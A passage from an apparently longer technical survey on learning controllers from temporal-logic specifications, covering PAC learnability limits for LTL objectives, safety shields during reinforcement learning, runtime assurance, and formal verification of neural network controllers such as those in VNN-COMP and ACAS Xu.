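A correct specification is of little use for synthesis without a model of the environment, and often nobody has one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its policy. The environment is usually treated as an MDP with known states and actions but unknown transition probabilities. For most LTL specifications, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of trials fixed in advance, unless it starts with some information about those probabilities.

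### What counts as learning

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee has two parameters. The error ε is the most that the learned policy's probability of success may fall below the best possible, and δ is the maximum chance that unlucky data lead to a worse policy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a policy whose probability of success is within 0.1 of the best.

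*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also limits the number of samples, which may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The limit cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because an algorithm that doesn't know them couldn't tell when to stop.

They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. "No collision in the next 20 steps" is finitary, but G ¬collision and F charger are not, because no finite number of steps can show that the first is true or that the second is false. The result holds even if the algorithm can start a simulator in any state.

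### Two environments that look alike

Suppose a robot can try a left door or a right door. At each try, the door opens with probability p and otherwise stays shut. In one environment, the left door leads to the charger and the right door to a staircase from which the robot can't return. In the other, the doors are swapped. The specification is F charger, and in both environments the best policy is to keep trying the correct door, which succeeds with probability 1.

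Until a door opens, the robot's observations are the same in both environments. The chance that a door opens within N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p = 0.001, the robot has a 0.61 probability of learning nothing from 500 tries.

Whatever policy the robot follows, its probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, because any door that opens leads to the charger in exactly one of them. If ε is below ½, a policy can therefore be good enough in at most one environment. An algorithm that has seen no door open can only guess, and in at least one environment its guess is wrong at least half the time. Its probability of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping this below δ requires

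N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 tries if p = 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions are the same in both cases, so no formula based only on them can give a sufficient number of tries for every p.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern that satisfies or violates it if repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions, a different continuation can reverse the outcome. For G F charger, the pattern is regular visits to the charger. The formula is true if the visits continue forever and false if they stop for good, however many there have been. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two environments with these patterns so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to choosing the correct door.

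They also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. In an environment like the one with two doors, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples the algorithms nearly always succeeded, but the number needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. Tests on a grid with traps gave similar results. The experiments can only illustrate the theorem, which also covers algorithms not yet written.

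### Why "forever" is different

Suppose a robot must choose one of two bays and wait there forever without being hit. The chance of a collision at each step is zero in one bay and 0.0001 in the other. After 1,000 steps in each bay, there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot has seen no collisions and so has no evidence about which bay is safe.

If the robot only has to wait 20 steps, the choice of bay hardly matters, because even the worse bay is safe with probability 0.998. With no time limit, as for the robot whose wheels slip, this probability is zero. An arbitrarily small error in an estimated probability can therefore change a policy's value from 1 to 0.

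*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently uses a pair of environments like these to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. That proof needs only one unlearnable specification. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each formula separately, so it identifies exactly which formulas are learnable.

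Over a finite horizon of H steps, a transition that occurs with probability p per step has at most an Hp chance of occurring. If p is so small that the algorithm never observes the transition, ignoring it has little effect on the probability of satisfying a finitary formula. The number of samples needed for such a formula therefore doesn't have to depend on p.

### Deadlines and discounting

A designer can therefore make a specification learnable by adding a deadline, but long deadlines require many more samples. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples required in the basic setting grows in proportion to SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon in steps, and ε is the allowed error. A robot that makes one decision per second makes 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour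 shift. Extending the horizon from 100 steps to a whole shift would multiply the number of samples by about 24 million.

Discounting avoids a sharp deadline by making later events count for less. For example, reaching the charger after k steps might earn a reward of γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, reaching it after 459 steps or more earns less than 0.01. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this idea by proving that an objective is learnable if an algorithm can calculate, for any permitted error, how many initial steps determine the objective's value to within that error.

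Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose a safe route always reaches the charger in 100 steps, while a shortcut takes one step and works half the time. With γ = 0.99, the safe route earns 0.37 and the shortcut 0.495, so the algorithm learns to take the shortcut. A γ closer to 1 would fix this example, but Alur and colleagues prove that no fixed discount factor works for all transition probabilities. How close γ must be to 1 depends on those probabilities, which the algorithm isn't given.

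Geometric LTL instead builds the discounting into the logic. Each temporal operator expires after a random time, so "always safe" means "safe until the operator expires". If the operator has a 0.001 chance of expiring at each step, a robot in the worse bay satisfies the requirement with probability 0.91 instead of zero. That probability is a reasonable measure of how risky the bay is, but no longer the probability of staying safe forever.

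### Knowing something about the probabilities

The designer can also keep the original specification and assume more about the environment. If the designer knows that each door opens with probability at least 0.001 on each try, 2,995 tries are enough to see a given door open with 95 per cent confidence. In general, such methods assume a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. A transition that hasn't appeared after enough trials is then probably impossible.

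The designer can't learn this bound from the data and has to get it from another source, such as knowledge of how the machine works. If the designer assumes 0.001 but the true probability is 0.0001, the robot has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no door open in 2,995 tries, instead of the 5 per cent that the designer expects. Such an assumption is hardest to justify for rare faults.

The designer may instead know the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. In the example with two doors, the graph shows which one leads to the charger, so the robot needs no samples. More generally, the graph determines the states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. The graph isn't enough if each door sometimes leads to the charger and sometimes to the stairs. The robot must then see the doors open enough times to compare them, which takes a long time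 if they rarely open.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour by its ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually settles in a set of states that it never leaves. T is the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run visits every state in that set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all memoryless policies. In the worse bay, a collision becomes 95 per cent likely only after about 30,000 steps, so T is at least that large for ε = 0.05.

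Their algorithm takes T as an input. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led straight to success. The best policy in this optimistic model either performs well or leads the robot to actions that need more trials. The algorithm runs this policy for T steps at a time, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the policy can reach only well-tested states within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within 6ε of the best possible, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

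In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep returning to two cells while avoiding a trap. The model combined with the automaton had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state and guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best. The run took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy with this setting, and they suggest that far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

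An upper bound on T can be calculated from p_min, but it grows exponentially with the number of states. In the grid example, where the smallest probability is 0.2, this bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19. Knowing p_min can therefore be enough for a guarantee in theory, but the guarantee may require an impossible amount of data.

### Checking a policy that already exists

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) is about checking a given policy rather than learning a good one. It studies whether samples are enough to prove that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. The proof is a ranking supermartingale, a function V that gives every state a non-negative number and, outside the target, falls on average by at least some fixed positive amount per step. Since V can't fall below zero, the system must eventually reach the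 target with probability 1.

For the robot at a busy door that lets it through one time in ten, V can be the expected number of tries remaining, which is 10 before the door and 0 beyond it. After one try, the average value of V is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so V falls by 1 on average. If the door is permanently locked, no such function exists.

Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge, no fixed number of samples based on the size of the MDP is enough to learn a valid V or to check a proposed one. An algorithm can't distinguish a locked door from one that rarely opens until the door opens. After a million failed tries, the door might be locked, or it might open one time in ten million.

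Learning is again possible if p_min is known. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, computes the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model, and uses this as V. The estimates don't have to be exact. If the algorithm estimates that the busy door opens with probability 0.11, it sets V to 9.1. In the real environment, V then falls by an average of 0.91 per try instead of 1, so it is still a valid proof. In larger models, errors could make V rise in some states, so Akshay and colleagues calculate how accurate the estimates must be. In their experiments, V often remained valid even when the estimates didn't meet this condition.

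### Convergence without a stopping time

The impossibility theorem doesn't prevent an algorithm from finding the best policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this when the goal is to reach a target. At stage k, the algorithm guesses that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough data for a PAC guarantee if the guess is right, with ε and δ also set to 1/2ᵏ.

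If the true p_min is 0.001, the guess is correct from stage 10 onwards. Eventually ε shrinks below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within ε of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities shrink fast enough that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. From some stage onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal.

But nobody can tell from the data when that stage has arrived. At stage 10, p_min could be 0.001, in which case the algorithm's guess is correct, or 0.0001, in which case the guess will be wrong until stage 14. In tests on standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly, which is encouraging for similar problems but doesn't guarantee the same for a new one. An engineer deciding whether to release a robot needs a bound that holds for the data already collected.

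### Confidence intervals for transition probabilities

Such a bound can come from estimating each transition probability with a margin of error and then synthesising a controller for the worst case. If an action leads to a certain next state in m of n independent trials, the estimate is m/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of this estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.05. Halving it takes four times as many trials.

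With several transitions, all the intervals must be correct at once. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. So to have 99 per cent confidence that all 400 intervals are correct, the designer can give each a failure probability of 0.01/400 = 0.000025. The margin for 1,000 trials rises only from 0.051 to 0.075, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With a million transitions, the margin would be 0.098.

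The intervals define a robust MDP, and the methods described earlier compute the best policy for its worst case. The robot that must make two crossings, for example, has an estimated success probability of 0.9 on each. If each estimate comes from 1,000 trials and the designer wants 99 per cent confidence overall, the margin of error on each is 0.055. The worst-case probability of completing both crossings is then 0.845² ≈ 0.71. The data therefore give 99 per cent confidence that the robot completes both crossings with probability at least 0.71.

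Guaranteeing 0.8 takes about 96,500 trials per crossing if the estimates stay at 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary here because it gives the same margin for every success probability, even though outcomes vary less when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Exact binomial confidence intervals would need roughly a quarter as many trials.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use learned intervals to build shields, which the next section covers. Palasamudram and colleagues need only the lower end of each interval. They calculate a pessimistic value by treating the probability these lower ends leave unassigned as failure, and an optimistic value by treating it as success. The true value lies between the two if the intervals are correct. With too little data, the two values may be 0 and 1, which are correct bounds but useless.

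Unobserved transitions bring back the problem of infinite horizons. Suppose the robot has waited in a bay for 1,000 steps without a collision. If the chance of a collision per step were above 0.0046, this record would have had a probability below 0.01. The designer can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the robot will stay safe for the next 20 steps with probability at least 0.91, and for the next 100 with probability at least 0.63. The guaranteed probability falls to 0.01 for the next 1,000 steps, and to zero with no time limit. But if the designer knows that any possible transition has a probability of at least 0.005, the same record rules out a collision with 99 per cent confidence, and the guarantee has no time limit.

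## Can a system be kept safe while it learns?

A robot that learns by trial and error normally learns which actions cause collisions by colliding, so some of the samples counted in the previous section would be crashes. A shield prevents this by checking each action before the robot takes it and blocking or replacing any that could lead to a violation.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) synthesise shields from temporal logic specifications. Their shield depends only on the specification, an abstraction of the environment, and the inputs and outputs it observes. The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it stays valid however the policy changes during training.

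### The robot and the cart on six cells

Suppose the robot and the cart share a ring of six cells instead of four. As before, the cart moves first, then the robot, and each can stay or move one cell. Of the 36 states, six are collisions. The first round of the safety game deletes the 12 states in which the robot and cart are neighbours. The second round deletes nothing, because a robot two cells from the cart can retreat whenever the cart approaches. The winning region is therefore the 18 states in which the robot and cart are two or three cells apart.

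The shield allows every reply that keeps the system in this region:

| Distance after the cart's move | Replies the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 3 | stay, or move either way |
| 2 | stay or retreat |
| 1 | retreat |

When the robot is three cells from a cart that stays still, it can safely make any of its three moves, since each leaves it at least two cells away. If the cart moves from two cells away to one, only retreating is safe. If the robot stayed, the cart could hit it on the next turn, and if it moved forward, it would collide with the cart immediately. An untrained policy that chooses moves at random would choose one of these two unsafe moves with probability 2/3.

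On the ring of four cells, the robot had only one safe reply to each of the cart's moves, so a shield would have left the learner nothing to decide. On six cells, the learner can choose among safe moves to pursue any reward, such as one for collecting parcels. The shield needs no information about the parcels.

This shield keeps the robot safe in every run from the first step of training, provided that the robot starts in the winning region and the cart obeys the rules. The shield can't ensure that the robot ever visits its charger. A robot that stays away forever violates G F charger, but no single action causes the violation, so the shield has no action to block.

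### Handing back control

Roderick Bloem and others introduced shields in 2015 to correct finished controllers, which may not detect that a shield has overridden them. Suppose a controller sends a surveillance drone from waypoint to waypoint, one leg per step. It commands the drone to fly from A to B while the airspace between them is closed, so the shield sends the drone to D instead. The controller will then issue its next command as if the drone were at B.

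If D has direct legs to B and to all of B's neighbours, the drone can obey the next order whatever it is, so the shield interferes for only one step. A shield is k-stabilising if it always stops interfering within k steps of an error, as long as the controller makes no further errors. In this example k is 1.

If D connects only to A and B, the drone can fall behind the controller's orders. When the controller orders it from D to C, it must first fly to B, and by the time it reaches C the controller may have ordered it somewhere else. The drone catches up as soon as the controller tells it to hover, but a controller that never does so could keep it one leg behind forever, so no value of k works. An admissible shield, designed for such cases, chooses corrections that let the interference end as soon as the controller's orders permit, but it doesn't guarantee when that will be.

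A reinforcement learner that observes its actual state avoids most of this difficulty, because it can choose its next action based on the state the shield has put it in.

### Safe but stuck

In all the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. But a shield can prevent a policy from completing its task.

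Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then placed obstacles on its usual path. The agent hit them without a shield. When a shield replaced every unsafe action with "stop", the agent halted in front of an obstacle and stayed there forever because its policy kept proposing the same blocked move.

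The proposed shield checks whether the policy would do something unsafe within the next few steps. If so, it simulates the environment with its own corrections included and recalculates which action is best. With no look-ahead, the agent still got caught in a loop. With one step of look-ahead, it found another route to the goal, taking 6 per cent more steps than necessary when averaged over several starting cells. Looking two steps ahead reduced this to 5 per cent but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

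The simulation only influences which safe action the agent chooses. A separate safety model checks each action before the agent takes it, so a mistake in the simulation can lengthen the route but can't cause a collision. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the shield has to account for everywhere they could go. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in the grids used in these experiments. A shield that rules out all of them may leave the agent no route.

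### A budget for violations

If the robot's wheels can slip, every move on the ring carries some risk, and a shield that permits no risk would block them all. Probabilistic shields keep the total probability of a violation below a limit. Earlier versions needed the exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals calculated from samples instead, which turns the model into a robust MDP.

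Suppose the specification must hold with probability at least λ. The shield starts with a violation budget of 1 − λ, the total probability of violation it may permit. For each state s, it computes β(s), an upper bound on the probability of a violation from s if the robot acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities take their worst values within the intervals. If β exceeds the budget in the initial state, the shield can't be built, either because there is too little data or because the task is too dangerous.

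At each step, the policy proposes a probability π(a) for each action a, together with a budget vₐ(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

Σₐ π(a) · max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ p(s′) vₐ(s′) ≤ y

where y is the current budget and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the intervals allow. The budget for a state must be at least β of that state, and β is 1 once a violation has occurred.

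For example, suppose a robot has a budget of 0.1 and comes to a series of shortcuts, each with a safe detour. According to the data, the risk of a collision on each shortcut is at most 0.04. If the robot takes the first one, the budget v that it can keep after crossing safely satisfies 0.04 × 1 + 0.96v = 0.1, so v is 0.0625. After a second shortcut it has about 0.023 left, so it can take the third with probability 0.59 and must otherwise take the detour. The total probability of a collision is then 0.1 in the worst case. If the true risk of each shortcut is 0.02, the total is about 0.05.

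The worst-case average of the budget never rises above its initial value, and a violation uses up a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the initial budget. This makes the shield sound, and the same bound holds in the real environment whenever the true probabilities lie inside the intervals.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is optimal if β is computed exactly. For every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals, the shield permits a policy that earns at least as much reward. As more data narrow the intervals, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe policy for the real environment.

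The shield's abstraction can leave out details that don't affect safety, but optimality also requires that the history of abstract states and actions determine the history of full states. In Pacman, for example, the shield can ignore the coins because Pacman's path determines which ones are left. It then needs only 4,624 states, while the coins alone can be in up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) configurations.

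### How the robust shield performed

The experiments used two versions of each of three tasks: Pacman, a grid with bombs, and media streaming. In ordinary Pacman, the player had to avoid the ghost with probability at least 0.95. In one version of the bomb grid, an agent that stepped on a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step, and this requirement had to hold with probability at least 0.99. In the other four environments, the required probability was only 0.5.

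The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and built intervals with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. They tested shields given the list of possible transitions and shields given only a lower bound on the transition probabilities. In both cases, measured safety met the required level wherever there was enough data to build a shield. In the version of Pacman where the player sometimes slips, small samples left the intervals too wide. With larger samples, rewards rose towards those achieved with a shield that used the exact probabilities.

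The comparison shields, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety when samples were small or moderate. Suppose an action causes a collision one time in ten. There is a 35 per cent chance that ten trials will produce no collisions. The estimated risk would then be zero, so a comparison shield would allow the action any number of times. A 95 per cent confidence interval from the same ten trials extends to a risk of 31 per cent, so the robust shield would treat the action as dangerous.

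The safety measurements came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 15 episodes without a violation would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the policy is safe with probability at least 0.82. The theorem is therefore much stronger evidence than the experiment that the policy meets the 0.99 requirement.

The theorem covers the training that follows the sampling, but not the sampling itself, which has to include dangerous actions and was done in a simulator. The bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each action in each cell requires 22.5 million in total. A robot trained in the real world has the same guarantee only if the simulator's probabilities match reality. If its wheels slip more often on the real floor than in the simulator, the true probability may lie outside the interval, even if the interval is correct for the simulator.

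### What other shields need in advance

Three other recent methods avoid sampling every action before training, but each depends on different information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a trusted backup controller. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a method that learns to estimate future costs without a model of the environment. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) offers three modes for different amounts of prior knowledge.

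| Method | Needed beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | backup controller, a set of states it never leaves, limits on disturbances, size of the sensor noise | low probability of violation, once the learned model is accurate |
| ProSh | a cost for each unsafe event and a limit on total cost | average cost within the limit, plus an allowance for errors in the cost estimate |
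| RECREG, exact | all transition probabilities | low probability of violation from the first step |
| RECREG, model-based | a time within which danger becomes apparent | low probability of violation, with high confidence, after enough trials |
| RECREG, model-free | the same time limit | low probability of violation once learning has converged |

Goodall uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and how uncertain the prediction is, to learn how the machine moves. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the machine took that action and the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. For each step, it calculates a region that should contain the machine with high probability. If all these regions are safe and the last lies within the set that the machine never leaves under the backup, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the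 backup acts immediately.

By the end of training, the method had a measured safety probability of 1 in all ten test environments. Early in training, however, it allowed some violations because the Gaussian process was still inaccurate. The theorem assumes that the model is accurate and that its prediction errors are close to normally distributed. When training ended, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield, so an engineer couldn't remove it.

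The method's usefulness depends heavily on the backup. In a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield replaced every action with the backup's, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright and collected the full 1,000 points for surviving. Although the method is meant for unknown dynamics, the researchers designed this backup from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. Without such knowledge, finding a good backup and proving which set of states it never leaves could be harder than the original learning problem.

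ProSh learns its backup as well. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. The shield uses these estimates to manage a cost budget, and it mixes in the action that appears safest when the policy would exceed the budget. If the critic is wrong by at most Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the average total cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20, while the cost limit was 10 in four of the six tests and 5 in the other two. The method doesn't measure Δ during training, so a user can't tell how large the excess could be.

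A limit on average cost is also weaker than a limit on the probability of a violation. A policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one run out of a hundred and zero in the others has an average cost of 10. ProSh stayed within its limit throughout training in two tests with simulated running robots. In a navigation task called Point Goal, ProSh's cost was below the limit on average, but the ProSh paper still judged it unsafe, along with every other method except one that earned almost no reward.

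RECREG learns one policy for the task and another that is as safe as possible. It allows an action from the task policy only if the safe policy could then take over with an acceptably low risk of violation. To calculate this risk from limited data, it assumes that any action that is too dangerous in the long run already shows an unacceptable risk within H steps. A small H is enough for a car that has passed its last chance to brake. For the bay with a 0.0001 chance of collision per step, H would have to be at least 513 for the risk to reach 5 per cent. The designer can't establish H from the data alone, just as they couldn't establish the lower bound on transition probabilities in the previous section.

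The model-based guarantee also requires many trials. For a grid with 225 states and five actions, with H = 20, an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound requires about nine billion visits to each state-action pair, apart from a constant factor. The system would therefore have to try the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to prevent. Goodall and Belardinelli report that their method nearly always achieved the required safety in small test environments, so the bound may be very pessimistic, but those results don't guarantee safety in a new environment.

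The learner may also keep proposing dangerous actions if it credits them with the rewards earned by the actions that replaced them. RECREG instead gives blocked actions a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards can't be negative.

The simplest way to divide a risk limit is to allow an equal amount at each step. A limit of 0.1 over 1,000 steps would allow only 0.0001 per step, which would rule out every shortcut in the earlier example. RECREG can instead carry over unused risk. Goodall and Belardinelli compared its exact mode with ProbShield, a method that divides its budget among the possible next states. ProbShield can in theory match the best safe policy, but its learner has to choose a budget for every next state as well as an action. RECREG earned more reward in all four tests, which suggests that a simpler shield can be better in practice even if its optimality guarantee is weaker.

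### Verified backups in engineering

Engineers used verified backup controllers long before anyone shielded a reinforcement learner. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't keep it safe. The general approach is called runtime assurance.

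Suppose the decision module in the braking car checks the state once a second, and the unverified controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car could travel 11 m and reach 12 m/s before the next check, and it would then need another 14.4 m to stop. The module must therefore switch to the brakes if the obstacle is less than 25.4 m away, even though the car could currently stop in 10 m. More frequent checks would reduce this margin.

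The proof has to cover the backup, the rule for switching to it, and how they interact with the rest of the machine. Alice's designers hadn't shown this for their emergency braking, which also tightened the limit on steering.

An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to keep it flying. DARPA has tested machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In 2023, an agent flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the agent, but DARPA reported that they didn't need to during the dogfights. DARPA counted 21 test flights in the programme.

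These flights showed that a learned agent could fly a real fighter at close range under supervision, but not that it would always obey its safety rules. Even if no pilot had intervened in any of the 21 flights, we could be 95 per cent confident only that pilots would need to intervene in fewer than about 13 per cent of similar flights. The safety pilots also differed from a verified backup controller, because no theorem guarantees that a person will recognise every danger in time.

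### Wrong models and wrong sensors

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. On the six-cell ring, the shield lets the robot stay two cells from the cart. If the cart can actually move two cells in one turn, it can hit the robot even though the shield works as designed.

The designer could include this faster movement in the model, but then no safe starting state would remain. From three cells away, the cart could move to one cell away. The robot could then retreat only to a distance of two, where the cart could hit it on the next turn. The designer would have to change something else, such as by giving the robot more space or a faster motor.

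Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the model is worth the effort when safe learning matters, and it can be much simpler than a full model of the task. In one media-streaming environment, the robust shield needed 2,222 states instead of 44,440, because the amount of data in the buffer affected the reward but not safety.

A shield also depends on the robot's sensors. Suppose a sensor sometimes reports the cart as one cell further away than it is. When the sensor reports a distance of two, the cart may be next to the robot. The original shield would allow the robot to stay, and the cart could hit it on the next turn.

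A shield designed for this error would make the robot retreat whenever the reported distance is one or two. At a reported distance of three, the cart might really be two cells away on either side, so the robot would have to stay where it is. The robot would be safe, but the shield would now leave the learner no choice of moves, as in the Hopper test. A better sensor would restore some choice. A shield that used earlier readings could also do so, because the cart moves at most one cell per turn, which would rule out some of its apparent positions. Both remedies require a known limit on the sensor's error, which is much harder to establish when the sensor is a camera and a neural network interprets its images.

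## Can a trained neural network controller be proved safe?

A shield corrects a learned policy while it runs but leaves the policy itself unproved. An engineer can instead fix the network's weights after training and try to prove that the network is safe. Properties of a single decision are the easiest to prove. Proving that the machine stays safe over many decisions also requires a model of how it moves.

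### Bounding the outputs of one network

A neural network computes its outputs in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find an input for which it fails.

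Take a network with two ReLU neurons that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic calculates the range of each neuron separately and adds the results. Each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. This is true but too loose to prove the condition. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, and interval arithmetic doesn't record that both neurons receive the same x.

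Splitting the inputs at 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so f lies in [0, 1]. If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f again lies in [0, 1]. Together the two cases give the exact range of f, which proves the condition.

Each ReLU neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases a verifier has to check, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but in practice many neurons stay on or stay off over the whole input set, so the verifier doesn't have to check both cases for them.

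Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives f(x) ≤ 1 without a split. The leading verifiers pass linear bounds like these through the whole network and split cases only where the resulting bound is still too loose.

### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers compare verifiers in VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. The regular track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94 per cent), giving proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. It ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

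| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |

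The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems. Some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons fixed. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, for which linear bounds are looser. The transformer benchmark also excluded problems that a simple method could solve, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

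Longer time limits help only up to a point. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained specifically to be easier to verify. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier left 5 per cent of the properties undecided overall, and 14 per cent for one network.

The competition can't confirm every claimed proof. Tools must supply any counterexample they report, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. Tools supply nothing comparable for a proof, so a claimed proof receives full points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, received credit for 204 "proofs", although its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, compared with 123 for the winner.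 No tool found a counterexample to ACT's claims, but they could still be wrong.

Verifiers also contain ordinary software bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-place tool, as incorrect, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second and solved 3,108 problems in the regular track without a penalty. It would matter less who wrote a verifier if a separate checker could confirm its results, as with the circuits that language models wrote for reactive synthesis. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal, which would require verifiers to output a proof that a simpler program could check.

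Most of the image problems concern robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular image don't change the network's answer. A proof of robustness doesn't show that the answer is right, and it covers no other image. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes further difficulties with networks that read camera images, including the lack of a formal specification. The next section covers these difficulties. A controller that receives a few measured numbers is easier to specify.

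### ACAS Xu, from table to networks

The aircraft networks in the competition come from ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP, with a large penalty for near collisions and smaller penalties for unnecessary advice. An algorithm then computed a table with a score for each piece of advice in each situation. This proved that the table's advice was the best for that model and those penalties, within the accuracy of the grid. It didn't prove that following the advice would always prevent a collision.

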